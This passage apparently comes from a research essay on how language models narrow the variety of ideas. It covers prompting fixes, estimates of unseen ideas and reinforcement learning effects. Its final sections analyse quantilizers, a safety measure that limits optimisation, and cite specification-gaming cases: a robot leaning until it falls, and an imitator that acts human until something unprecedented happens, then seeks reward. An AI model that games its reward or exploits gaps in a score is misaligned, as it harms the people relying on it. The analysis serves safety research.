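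With step-by-step prompting, the model drafted ten ideas, checked whether they were bold and different, revised them and then wrote the descriptions. This raised diversity by 0.019. The older study probably found a larger benefit because the original GPT-4 was more repetitive, which left more room to improve.

Giving each of 20 sessions a different persona, such as a nursing student on night shifts, did much better, closing over 80% of the gap in diversity between GPT-4o's standard prompt and the students. Role-playing alone does not explain the gain. When the personas were nearly identical first-year business students, diversity was only about 0.69, barely above the standard prompt's 0.679.

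In the reanalysis of the circular-economy ideas, random personas made GPT-4's ideas more alike in all four comparisons with plain prompts, raising mean similarity from 0.465 to 0.560 in one of them. That study used an older model, a different task and only 30 ideas per condition, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but personas clearly don't increase diversity in every setting.

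Constraints, such as requiring the product to fold flat enough to fit in an envelope, help by ruling out obvious answers. Terwiesch and colleagues tested five levels of eccentricity for both personas and constraints. The best constraints were extreme but physically possible, such as fitting inside a walnut shell, and left the ideas only 0.018 less diverse than the students'. Surreal constraints, such as making the product from solidified moonlight, left a gap of 0.040. The varied student personas had a gap of 0.029 in the same analysis, compared with 0.016 in the table, so it isn't settled whether personas or constraints work better.

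More eccentric prompts also moved the generated ideas farther from the students' ideas and into new clusters. A set of ideas can therefore become more diverse without including more of what people would have thought of.

Random text unrelated to products barely helped. The sonnets raised diversity by only 0.007, which is within the margin of error. Asking the model to make each idea bolder lowered diversity, because many of the revised ideas acquired scents. The model seems to repeat the same bold changes, just as it repeats the same products.

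Having the model solve problems taken from students' ideas worked fairly well, but much of the variety came from the students. The model saw 100 student ideas and proposed ten new solutions to each problem, and the researchers kept one at random. This is a sensible way to divide the work between people and a model, but it gives little evidence of how varied a model's ideas can be without human input.

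The researchers measured only diversity for these sets, not purchase intent, so the effect on quality is unknown. Quality may have fallen, since student ideas far from GPT-4's tended to appeal less to buyers, and a product that fits inside a walnut shell is probably harder to sell than a desk organiser.

### Whether training has to change

In the first version of their study, Jiang and colleagues concluded from the min-p test that restoring diversity required changes to training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling method doesn't show that prompts or other methods would also fail. They add that the study never showed that any change in training would help.

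Both objections are sound, and the second version of the study makes a weaker claim. It says that methods applied during generation are an important part of the solution, and that training is also crucial because users would otherwise have to choose and configure those methods themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues had already answered that companies could do this for users by setting a system prompt or rewriting requests automatically.

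Some methods of restoring diversity would work better than others if a company applied them for all its users. If every user got the same prompt telling the model to write as a poet, the model's answers might converge on a new set of common responses. Drawing a different persona for each request would avoid this, but the company would also have to recognise which requests call for variety, since someone who asks about a medical dose doesn't want an unusual answer.

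Evidence suggests that training can also help. In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) changed preference training so that a good story counts for more if it differs from the other stories written to the same prompt. This should counteract the pull towards familiar text. They report that the output of their best model, with 8 billion parameters, matched a human-written dataset in diversity and was similar in quality to that of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The Hivemind study lacked this kind of evidence, though the result covers only creative writing. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* provides similar evidence for training on demonstrations.

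*PRISM* (2026) trains a model to give several kinds of correct answer, using a control that the user or developer can set when sampling. In maths and coding, the model's answers stayed diverse during later reinforcement learning, while a model that started from ordinary demonstrations narrowed to fewer answers. The method may be harder to apply to stories, because a program can check whether maths and coding answers are correct, but training on stories would need a reliable way to tell a new idea from a bad one.

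*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) also builds the control into training. It uses reinforcement learning with explicit mode tokens, labels that specify which kind of answer the model should give. The model learns what the labels mean during training, but someone still has to vary them when generating text, so methods like this one depend on both stages.

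## How many distinct ideas repeated sampling reaches

Someone who finds a model repetitive can also draw more answers without changing the prompt or settings. Model answers cost very little, so drawing more of them may turn up even an idea that appears once in a thousand answers. How much this helps depends on how probable the missing ideas are.

### The chance of finding a rare idea

If an idea has probability p, one draw misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding it at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. Adding up these chances for every idea gives the expected number of distinct ideas:

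E[distinct ideas after n draws] = Σ (1 − (1 − pᵢ)^n)

Pool A, with ten ideas at 10% each, yields about 9.95 distinct ideas in 50 draws. Pool B, with one idea at 80% and twenty at 1% each, yields 8.9. B overtakes A at about 60 draws, and after 300 draws B has yielded about 20 ideas, while A has only 10 to yield.

If each draw has probability p of producing a particular idea, it takes about 3/p draws to have a 95% chance of seeing that idea at least once. That is 300 draws for an idea with a probability of 1% and three million for one with a probability of one in a million. At the rates in Parikh's census, asking 20 students to name a fruit would be enough for a 95% chance of getting "orange" at least once, but a model would have to be asked about 825 times.

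More draws cannot produce an idea whose probability is zero. If Pool A is what people would write, Pool B contains only one of their ten ideas, and a million draws from B would still cover only that one. Models rarely give a text a probability of exactly zero, unless a setting such as min-p removes unlikely tokens. But repeated sampling finds a rare idea only if the model makes it likely enough to appear in a practical number of draws, and a probability of one in a trillion is too low.

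### Estimating what has not appeared yet

Nobody knows the probability of every idea a real model might give, but the Good-Turing estimate shows roughly how much a sample has missed. *Missing mass* is the total probability of everything that is not in the sample, as *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines it. The estimate is the number of ideas that appeared exactly once, f₁, divided by the number of draws:

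estimated missing mass = f₁ / n

An idea with probability p appears exactly once in n draws with probability n p (1 − p)^(n−1). Summing this over all ideas and dividing by n gives Σ p (1 − p)^(n−1), which is the expected missing mass after n − 1 draws. This is very close to the expected missing mass after n draws. The table shows the expected values for Pool B.

| Draws | Ideas seen | Ideas seen exactly once | Good-Turing estimate | True missing mass |
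|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.9 | 6.1 | 12.2% | 12.1% |
| 100 | 13.7 | 7.4 | 7.4% | 7.3% |
| 300 | 20.0 | 3.0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

An estimate from a single sample of 50 draws would be less accurate, because the number of ideas seen once typically varies by about two, which shifts the estimate by about four percentage points.

To use this on a model, one could ask it the same question in 100 separate sessions, group the answers by idea and count the ideas that occur only once. If seven ideas occur once, the next answer has about a 7% chance of being new. This probability is close to what Moon and colleagues' diversity growth rate measures for essays. The estimate depends on how finely the answers are grouped, because almost every answer looks new if small differences in wording count as different ideas. The draws must also be independent, so the method doesn't apply when a model is given its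 earlier answers and avoids them.

A low estimate means that more draws from the same source would add little new, but the source may still lack ideas that people would suggest. After 1,000 draws from Pool B, the estimate would be almost zero, although nine of Pool A's ten ideas would still be missing.

A small sample can miss ideas even when there are few to find. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) considers answers whose meanings follow Zipf's law, where the second most common meaning is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. If there are more than four meanings, ten draws should miss at least one on average. NoveltyBench used ten answers per prompt, so its counts probably understate how many different answers the more varied models can give.

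Estimating the number of missing ideas is harder than estimating their total probability, since a missing mass of 12% could be twelve ideas at 1% or 1,200 at 0.01%. A common method also uses f₂, the number of ideas seen exactly twice, and estimates that at least f₁² / (2f₂) ideas remain unseen. For Pool B after 50 draws, the expected values of f₁ and f₂ are 6.1 and 1.5, which gives an estimate of about 12.3, compared with a true average of 12.1. The method works well here because all the rare ideas are equally likely. If some were much rarer than others, the estimate would be too low.

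In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) use this method to estimate how many useful prompt fragments their search has missed. They collect fragments from the web, a language model's suggestions and an automatic prompt optimiser. They caution that the estimate covers only fragments these sources could still produce, not those another source might find.

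### Estimates for real models

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied a refined version of the Good-Turing estimator to model output. Their procedure queries a model many times, discards invalid answers and groups the rest by idea. It then counts how many ideas appeared once, twice and so on, and uses those counts to estimate how many distinct ideas a larger number of queries would produce.

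When GPT-4o was asked 30,000 times for 20 mathematical theorems, it produced 702 different valid ones. Its estimated total, which includes theorems it could produce but hadn't yet, was 1,189. GPT-3.5 produced more, 868, but its estimated total was lower, at 1,064, because fewer of its theorems were rare in its answers. Counting only the theorems produced can therefore rank two models differently from estimating their totals.

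Li and colleagues also gave nine models two open-ended tasks, 1,000 times each. One was to describe an application of language models, and the other was to invent a job the model might like if it could dream like a human. The table gives the results for four of the models.

| Model | Applications seen | Applications, estimated total | Jobs seen | Jobs, estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 165 | 714 | 409 | 1,680 |
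| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 696 | 3,013 | 133 | 543 |
| Llama 3 3B | 428 | 1,926 | 770 | 3,386 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 21 | 37 | 3 | 10 |

Gemini 1.5 Flash gave three different jobs in 1,000 answers, while Llama gave 770. Which model gives more distinct ideas depends on the task, since Claude gave over four times as many applications as GPT-4o but only a third as many jobs.

For most models, the observed ideas were about 23% of the estimated total. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that models typically express only a modest part of what they could generate. That conclusion is doubtful because the estimates extrapolate to 100 times as many queries. According to *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026), the standard extrapolation works well up to a doubling of the sample but can become unstable beyond that. The refined version limits how much each rare idea counts, which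 prevents wild results. With the settings used here, each idea seen once adds 5.8 to 9.5 unseen ideas to the estimate. If all 1,000 answers had been different, the estimated total would have been about 6,800 to 10,500, even if the model could produce millions of ideas.

Li and colleagues checked the method by hiding part of their data on theorems and diseases and predicting how many new items the hidden part contained. The predictions were accurate, but the hidden part was at most three times the size of the visible part. The job and application counts also depend on an embedding threshold, so the same job with a different explanation may sometimes count as a new one.

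The theorem estimates also depended on how the model was used, so they don't measure a fixed stock of ideas. Both the number of distinct ideas seen and the estimated total were highest at a temperature of 1 with no limit on unlikely tokens, and clearer instructions raised them too.

### A thousand product ideas

Terwiesch and colleagues tested whether a larger pool of model ideas would cover the 200 student product ideas described earlier. They embedded each idea in 512 dimensions and used the full embeddings for the test, but projected them onto a flat map for display. On one map, divided into 35 squares, the students' ideas fell in 20 squares and 200 GPT-4 ideas fell in 16.

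The researchers measured the cosine distance from each student idea to the closest GPT-4o idea. They started with a random pool of 100 GPT-4o ideas and enlarged it to 200, 300, 500, 750 and then 1,000.

| Distance from student ideas to the closest GPT-4o idea | 100 GPT-4o ideas | 1,000 GPT-4o ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.546 | 0.478 |
| Largest | 0.762 | 0.711 |

The average distance fell by 12% and showed no sign of levelling off. Terwiesch and colleagues describe the coverage as almost reaching the human level, but their results for this test include no human comparison. They cite research suggesting that such idea spaces contain thousands of unique ideas, so a second class of students would probably miss many of the first class's ideas too. Without knowing how close a student idea is to the nearest idea from another group of students, we can't tell whether 0.478 is close to the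 human level or far from it.

The steady decline is also weaker evidence than it may seem that larger pools contain new kinds of ideas. As the pool grows, the distance from a student's idea to the closest idea in the pool can only fall or stay the same. It can fall even if the new ideas are all variations on desk organisers, because some variations will happen to lie nearer to the student's idea. A count of the student ideas for which readers found the same product in the pool would be easier to interpret.

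The distance to the student idea that was hardest to match fell by only 7%. If each tenfold increase in the pool brought the same reduction, GPT-4o would need about 37 million ideas to get as close to that idea as it now is to the average one. This is only an illustration, because it extrapolates from a single extreme idea, but it suggests that some of the students' ideas have very low probability under this prompt. Terwiesch and colleagues leave open why some regions are hard to reach. Missing the ideas there may matter little commercially, since student ideas far from GPT-4's tended to have lower purchase intent, but that link was weak.

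A less diverse set of ideas can also cover human ideas about as well as a more diverse one. The study's regression of purchase intent on distance implies that the average student idea was at a distance of about 0.53 from the closest of the 200 original GPT-4 ideas. That is about the distance expected for 200 GPT-4o ideas, although GPT-4's ideas were much more alike. GPT-4 generated half of its ideas after being shown successful student ideas, which may have brought its ideas closer to the students'.

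GPT-4o wrote these ideas in long lists, which probably helped it cover more of the students' range. If a thousand users each asked for one idea in a separate session, the resulting ideas would probably cover less of that range.

### Duplicates among research ideas

An early test of scale, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), had a model generate 4,000 short research ideas. Only 200 of them (5%) were not duplicates. The share of new ideas fell with each batch, and the number of distinct ideas eventually levelled off. The study concludes that generating more after that mostly repeats old ones.

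An idea counted as a duplicate if its cosine similarity to any earlier idea on the same topic was above 0.8. This rule gets stricter as the pool grows. If two different ideas passed the threshold by accident in one of every 1,000 comparisons, an idea compared with 1,000 earlier ones would have a 63% chance of at least one false match. Schaeffer and colleagues found a far higher rate of false matches at this threshold when they reanalyzed short answers, though research ideas are longer and the embedding model may differ. The repetition is probably real, but the figure of 200 could be far too low, and the rule itself could cause part of the levelling off.

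A different procedure can also raise the plateau. *Nova* (2024) had a model plan and search for outside knowledge in several rounds, and reports 3.4 times as many unique novel ideas as without this planning. The model was therefore capable of more ideas than it produced without planning. Adding new information to the prompt can make an idea likely that was nearly impossible before.

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the kinds of research that people and models propose. It takes published papers, identifies each one's central idea and reconstructs the earlier work that idea could have come from. Models then propose an idea from the same background. The study classifies human and model ideas by the gap they claim to fill and their type of contribution, and finds that the models' ideas cover a substantially narrower part of this classification.

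This evidence is among the most relevant to plans because it compares strategies as well as topics, but applying it to plans outside research is an inference. The human ideas had all led to finished papers, and a language model helped extract them, which could have distorted the comparison in either direction.

Counting distinct ideas also doesn't show whether they work. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas from experts or a model. Each spent over 100 hours and wrote a short paper. Once reviewers saw the results, their scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the experts'. Some ideas that look good and distinct before they are tried may therefore add little to the range of useful ideas.

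### Problems with checkable answers

In maths and programming, a program can check every answer, so researchers can measure how many problems a model solves over many samples without judging whether two ideas are the same. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. If each sample solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of k samples solves it is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The same formula gives the chance of finding a rare idea that appears in each sample with probability p.

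Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. Training raises the rate to 90% on seven of them and lowers it to zero on the other three. With one sample per problem, the base model solves 0.5 problems on average and the trained model solves 6.3. The base model overtakes the trained model at 24 samples per problem. With 50, the base model solves 9.2 on average and the trained model solves seven, the most it can.

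Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in models trained by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The trained models did better than their base models with few samples, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the maths benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 samples. During one training run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with a single sample but gradually fell with 256 samples.

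Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. A model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The base models also did better on programming tasks, where guessing is nearly impossible, although the models used as the base for those tasks had usually already been trained to follow instructions.

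Lower randomness explains only part of the narrowing. When the researchers raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's, it did slightly better with many samples but still worse than the base model. Training had apparently changed which solutions were likely, as well as how much probability went to the most likely ones.

On easier problems, models may differ little after repeated sampling. Karouzos and colleagues report that all their Olmo 3 models solved 94% to 97% of GSM8K problems within 16 samples, although on a single attempt the base model solved only 56% and the final Think model 93%. If the base model had a 56% chance on every problem, 16 attempts would solve practically all of them, so its chance must be far lower on the few percent it missed. An average success rate doesn't show that such problems exist, just as average similarity doesn't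 show that ideas are missing.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts the pattern but argues that reinforcement learning doesn't have to produce it. In standard training, a problem that the model never solves gives it no correct attempt to reinforce, and training on the problems it can solve may make some rare solutions disappear. The paper argues that outside structure, such as a suitable sequence of problems, can give the model something to learn from and enable it to solve problems that it previously couldn't solve even with many samples.

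Yue and colleagues found that training on worked solutions from a stronger model can add solutions, because the trained model did better than its base model at every number of samples they tested. Training on demonstrations can therefore help a model reach new solutions in one domain even if it makes the model's stories more alike, as it did in Olmo 3. Both papers leave open the possibility of better forms of reinforcement learning. The 2025 results come from openly available models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't set a limit on what larger or later training runs can add.

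## What a narrow imitator means for choosing among plans

Someone who draws thousands of ideas from a model can score them and keep the best. Doing the same with plans is riskier, because no score covers everything that matters and a thorough search tends to find plans that exploit the gaps. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. The page announces Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016), which proposes picking at random among fairly good plans instead of taking the best one.

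No published work appears to connect quantilizers with the research on homogenization, so any conclusion about the two together is an inference rather than an experimental result.

### The quantilizer and its guarantee

A quantilizer needs a reference distribution over plans, a score for each plan and a fraction q. It ranks the plans by expected score and keeps the best ones until their combined reference probability reaches q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their reference probabilities. At q = 100%, it imitates the reference distribution. As q approaches zero, it always picks the best plan that the reference distribution could produce.

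If D(a) is the probability of plan a in the reference distribution, the quantilizer picks it with probability:

Q(a) = D(a)/q for plans in the top share, and 0 for all others

A plan on the boundary gets only the probability that is left, so Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. Now let c(a) be any cost that the score ignores, as long as it is never negative. Multiplying by the cost and adding up all plans gives the guarantee:

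E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ D(a) c(a) / q = E_D[c] / q

If one in a million plans in the reference distribution would crash the market, a quantilizer with q at 1% picks such a plan at most 1 time in 10,000. The derivation works for every cost function c, so nobody has to know the hidden cost in advance.

No other rule with this guarantee achieves a higher expected score. A single plan could carry all of the cost, so a rule that is safe for every possible cost can't make any plan more than 1/q times as likely as before. The quantilizer achieves the highest expected score within that limit by making the top-scoring plans as likely as the limit allows.

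The guarantee is relative to the reference plans, so it means little if those plans are already harmful on average. MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to be very good or very bad. Repetition is a problem because the increases in likelihood multiply. If a quantilizer uses a q of 10% separately for each of five steps, it can make a harmful sequence 100,000 times as likely as in the reference distribution, compared with 10 times if it picks a whole plan at once.

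*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also requires a limit on how far the score can underrate a plan. Without that limit, hidden benefits could offset hidden costs in the average ordinary plan, and a quantilizer might select plans with the costs but not the benefits.

### People as the reference, and a model in their place

Human plans make a good reference because they meet many requirements that nobody thinks to write down. MIRI describes a system that has to cure cancer and does so by making another terminal illness more common. People would rarely propose this, so a quantilizer based on their plans would rarely choose it.

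But nobody can write down the distribution of human plans, and collecting thousands of them for every new task would be slow. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests training a model on human text and prompting it to describe how a good person would accomplish the task. A program would then quantilize by drawing about 1/q plans from the model and returning the best.

This shortcut keeps the guarantee. A program that keeps the best of n plans can choose plan a only if a is among the n, which happens with probability at most n × D(a). Its expected cost is therefore at most n times that of the reference distribution. The search is slightly weaker, though, because 100 draws have only a 63% chance of including a plan from the top 1%.

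Carey tested quantilizers that learned from human play in three simulated tasks. In one, a hopping robot earned its explicit reward for leaning forward, although the real aim was to move. An agent trained to maximise the reward leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers did better on the real aim than reward-maximising agents in all three tasks, but one clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task. Carey points out that the guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, while these approximated the top share of a sample of human play. The samples were also small. In one task, the experimenter supplied all 901 runs, so a q of 1% leaves nine runs by one person.

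LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, but the quantilizer still clearly shows what changes when a model replaces people as the source of plans. The guarantee is then based on the average harm of the model's plans, and the quantilizer can choose only among plans the model would write.

### A good plan that the imitator rarely produces

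Suppose the best plan for a task makes up 1% of what people would propose and 0.01% of what the imitator proposes. With q at 1%, a quantilizer based on people always picks this plan, because it makes up the entire top 1% of the human distribution. The plan makes up only a hundredth of the imitator's top 1%, so a quantilizer based on the imitator picks it 1% of the time.

How much this matters depends on how good the other plans are. If the best plan is worth 100 points and the others are worth 60, the average result falls from 100 to 60.4. If the others are worth 98, it falls only to about 98.

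Lowering q to 0.01% would make the imitator-based quantilizer pick the best plan every time, but it would loosen the cost bound from 100 times the reference distribution's expected cost to 10,000 times. Drawing more samples and keeping the best one also loosens the bound. A 95% chance of drawing the best plan at least once takes 299 draws from people and 29,956 from the imitator, and the expected cost of the plan kept can be at most that many times the expected cost of a single draw from the same source.

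The closest precedent is a problem in the AI Alignment Forum post *renyi divergence as a secondary objective*, which involves an AI that can solve Sudoku, but not the way a person would. If the AI trains an imitator of human solutions, the imitator will usually fail to solve the Sudoku. A quantilizer that uses the imitator as a reference will usually fail too, unless q is very small. The post is about ability rather than diversity, but the arithmetic is the same.

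A bound of 10,000 can be as safe as a bound of 100, because a narrow imitator may also make rare disasters rarer. If people propose a disastrous plan once in a million times and the imitator does so once in 100 million, the chance of picking it is at most one in 10,000 both for people with q at 1% and for the imitator with q at 0.01%. If narrowing suppressed good and bad rare plans equally, it would increase computing time without reducing safety.

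A real imitator may not be so even-handed. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies an idealised imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the human behaviour it has seen, giving more weight to shorter ones. One such program acts like a person until something unprecedented happens, then does whatever earns the most reward. Until that event, the human data can't count against this program, so the imitator must give it some probability.

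Each extra bit of program length halves that probability. If the program needed only 13 extra bits, the imitator would assign it a probability of about 0.012%. With q at 1%, such behaviour could make up at most 1.2% of the quantilizer's choices, but with q at 0.01% it could make up all of them. The real number of bits would probably be larger, but the example shows how lowering q to recover a lost plan can also admit plans that no person would choose.

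More training data helps only very slowly, because simple things keep happening for the first time. Cohen and colleagues also trained a real model, Mixtral-8x7B, with a penalty for departing from its own base version. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. They propose instead an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, though nobody yet has a practical way to build one. It might not recover lost plans either, because a model that is narrow but confident would not ask for help.

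Carey states the problem formally. If a strategy gives any probability to an action that the human demonstrators never take, there is no limit to how badly it might perform. The performance of people's plans therefore does not guarantee anything about the performance of the imitator's average plan.

### Rare, missing and crowded-out plans

An imitator can underproduce a good plan in several ways that call for different remedies. In the table, people choose a common plan 10% of the time and each of 90 others 1% of the time, and one of the 90 is the best. The first imitator produces the best plan less often than people do, and the second never produces it. The third overuses the common plan, which reduces the share of every other plan equally.

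| | People | Best plan rarer | Best plan missing | Common plan overused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the common plan | 10% | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Share of the best plan | 1% | 0.01% | 0% | 0.22% |
| How often a quantilizer picks the best plan (q = 1%) | 100% | 1% | 0% | 22% |
| Draws for a 95% chance of seeing it | 299 | 29,956 | no number is enough | 1,347 |
| Chance that two random plans match | 1.90% | 1.91% | 1.91% | 64.0% |

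Average similarity, like the chance of a match in the last row, hardly changes when a rare plan is lost, so we can't use it to detect that the best plan has become rarer or disappeared. It rises sharply only when the common plan takes over, which harms the search least of the three changes.

If the best plan has become rarer, a smaller q or more samples will recover it, with the trade-offs described above. Mixing sources is another option. If a tenth of the plans come from people, the best plan's share rises to 0.109%, and the quantilizer can be certain to pick it with a cost bound of about 917 instead of 10,000. But finding it with 95% probability takes 2,747 draws, about 275 of them from people. Since 299 human plans would have been enough without the model, the mixture saves little human work. Mixing is more attractive if the second source takes little effort to sample, such as another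 model, a base model or a very different prompt.

If the imitator never produces the plan, changing q or drawing more samples will not help. The plan must come from another source, or the imitator must be given new information that enables it to propose the plan. Plans from people keep the link to human behaviour, but a search program or a deliberately eccentric prompt may produce some that no person would try.

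An overused common plan is the easiest to deal with. Lowering q to 0.22% restores certainty with a bound of 450, and repeated copies of the common plan mostly waste computing time. Deleting the copies and choosing evenly among the distinct plans would break the guarantee, because a strange plan that appeared once in 1,000 draws would then count as much as one that appeared 800 times. If the common plan has a hidden flaw, that flaw contributes eight times as much to the average cost, even before any division by q, because the imitator chooses the plan eight times as often as people do.

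A better correction would make each plan about as common as it is among people. *BehaviorBench* (2026), which tests models on behavioural science tasks, finds, like CogGym, that most general-purpose models describe the spread of human answers better than they sample from it. A developer could therefore draw plans from a model, ask it how often people would choose each one, and reweight the plans to match. This might correct an overused plan and partly restore a rare one, but it can't restore a plan that never appears in the sample.

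### Which of these losses the evidence suggests

Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, measured coverage directly on unusual uses for objects, lists of unrelated words and Harry Potter fan fiction. They randomly split human responses into a reference sample and a second sample of equal size, then drew the same number of responses from a model. They counted a reference response as covered by either of the other two samples if at least one response in that sample had an embedding within a set distance of the reference response's embedding.

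| Task | Covered by other people | Covered by models, temperature 0.3 | Covered by models, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 89% | 21% | 50% |
| Unrelated words | 89% | 22% | 55% |
| Fan fiction | 89% | 40% | 53% |

The model figures are averages over five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. When the models' responses were pooled, each added model increased coverage by less than the one before, and the pool still covered less than a single human sample. The percentages depend on how close responses must be to count as a match. For unusual uses, the models' coverage was 21% of the human level with a strict threshold and 60% with a loose one, and it stayed below the human level at every threshold tested.

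The models' shortfall relative to other people was largest for human responses far from the centre of the distribution, which other people also covered less often. This would be expected if models make unusual responses rarer, though some might be missing altogether. A single sample size can't distinguish the two, because a plan with a probability of 0.01% will usually be absent from 1,000 draws, just as a plan with zero probability would be.

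The models' responses also stayed close to human ones. At a temperature of 1, between 92% and 97% of them fell within the set distance of at least one human response, compared with 90% to 93% for the second human sample. This is mildly reassuring about harm, but the test can't detect the rare departures from human responses that matter most for a quantilizer.

Theories of reward training show how a strategy can become much rarer without vanishing. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyses training with a penalty that keeps every strategy of the original model possible, but a strategy whose reward is far enough ahead still takes nearly all the probability. For example, a strategy that starts at 10% ends up with at least 99% if its lead in reward is 90 times the weight of the penalty. By the same formula, any other strategy keeps at most a ninetieth of its original share,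 so one that started at 1% falls to about 0.011% or less, which is close to the hundredfold loss in the worked example.

This mechanism would make the best plan rarer only if the training reward ranked it below another plan. If training rewarded the same goal the quantilizer pursues, the best plan should become more common. The danger is greater when training rewards what raters like and the user wants something else.

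Even when the goals match, training can lose good options. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that trained systems often settle on a few of several courses of action with nearly equal rewards. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that in an idealised setting, even the best responses can become exponentially less likely during training. A penalty for moving away from the base model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to let the model improve pulls back strongly only after most of the decline has happened.

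### Whether results from creative tasks apply to plans

Most of the evidence on homogenization comes from single sentences, short lists and stories of a few hundred words. A plan usually involves more choices, and small differences in each can compound. If a plan depends on five independent choices and people make each one 40% of the time, they produce the whole plan 1% of the time (0.4⁵). A model that makes each choice 16% of the time produces it only 0.01% of the time. Moderate narrowing at each choice is therefore enough to create the gap in the worked example.

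There is some evidence that combinations lose more variety than their parts do. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 830 ideas from 83 people with the same number from a model. The people's ideas covered 28 categories and 196 unique combinations, while the model's covered 23 categories but only 85 combinations. Step-by-step reasoning raised the model's totals to 27 categories, almost the human number, but only 152 combinations. These ideas were short, and the steps of a real plan are rarely independent, so longer plans may lose more or less variety than this suggests.

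Constraints could also shrink the gap. Plans allow fewer options than stories because they must fit a budget, a deadline and the laws of physics. If only three approaches can work, people may cluster on them about as much as a model does. But de Rooij and Biskjaer found in a meta-analysis that working with AI made people's work most alike on defined problems, which resemble planning more than storytelling does.

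*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) is more directly about planning, since it analyzes theoretically how a model learns to find valid paths. Without a penalty for moving away from the base model, the variety of the model's paths keeps declining. The penalty preserves more valid paths if the base model is reasonably capable, but it lowers training accuracy.

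Plans can also fail in a way that stories can't. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) trained imitators on action sequences with several valid routes. Some baseline imitators collapsed to an average of the routes, and none of their runs succeeded. Similarly, a driver who averages passing a tree on the left and passing it on the right will hit the tree. Because a language model draws one token at a time, it is more likely to commit to one route. But it might still combine steps from incompatible plans, and a diversity measure would not detect that the resulting plan doesn't work.

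Because plans can fail, some loss of variety is also harmless. Some of the diversity that post-training removes consists of errors, and a quantilizer discards low-scoring plans anyway. If half of people's plans are unworkable and an imitator leaves out only those, the best plan goes from 1% of people's plans to 2% of the imitator's.

The worked example also assumes that the best plan comes from people's rare ideas, which may be wrong. GPT-4 wrote most of the top-rated product ideas in the study by Terwiesch and colleagues. If the same were true of plans, a model could give the best plan more probability than people do, and a quantilizer based on the model would find it more easily. But the product ratings measured purchase intent based on short descriptions, and Si and colleagues found that ratings of model-written research ideas fell more than those of human ideas once people had carried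 them out.

Comparing the imitator with a whole population sets a high standard, because one person's plans are narrow too. If a plan makes up 1% of what people propose, it could be that everyone proposes it one time in a hundred, or that one person in a hundred always proposes it. In the second case, a quantilizer based on a randomly chosen person would have a 99% chance of never finding the plan. A single careful expert may still be the better reference for some purposes, since a large population includes reckless people as well as inventive ones.

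The choice of imitator also matters. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes using a model trained to predict human text, whereas most studies of homogenization tested post-trained assistants. A base model should be less narrow, unless the request for a plan leads it to answer like an assistant, as happened with the prompts in the metaphor experiments.

### How to measure the coverage of plans

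A direct study could extend Yang and colleagues' design to plans. Researchers would choose tasks with many workable solutions that experts or a simulation can score, such as cutting a hospital's waiting times within a fixed budget. They would recruit perhaps 2,000 people to write one plan per task under supervision, then randomly split the plans in half. A smaller group would write several plans each, to show how narrow one person's range of plans is.

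Judges who don't know each plan's source would decide whether two plans use the same strategy, because embeddings may miss a difference in one decisive step. They would then score each plan for success and flag side effects that the score leaves out. The quantilizer's guarantee depends on those side effects, so the study would need to measure them as well as coverage.

The first half of the human sample would identify the best human plans, and the second would show how common they are. Using the same half for both would make rare plans look more common than they are, because a plan that appears once in a sample of 1,000 has an estimated probability of 0.1% even if its true probability is 0.01%.

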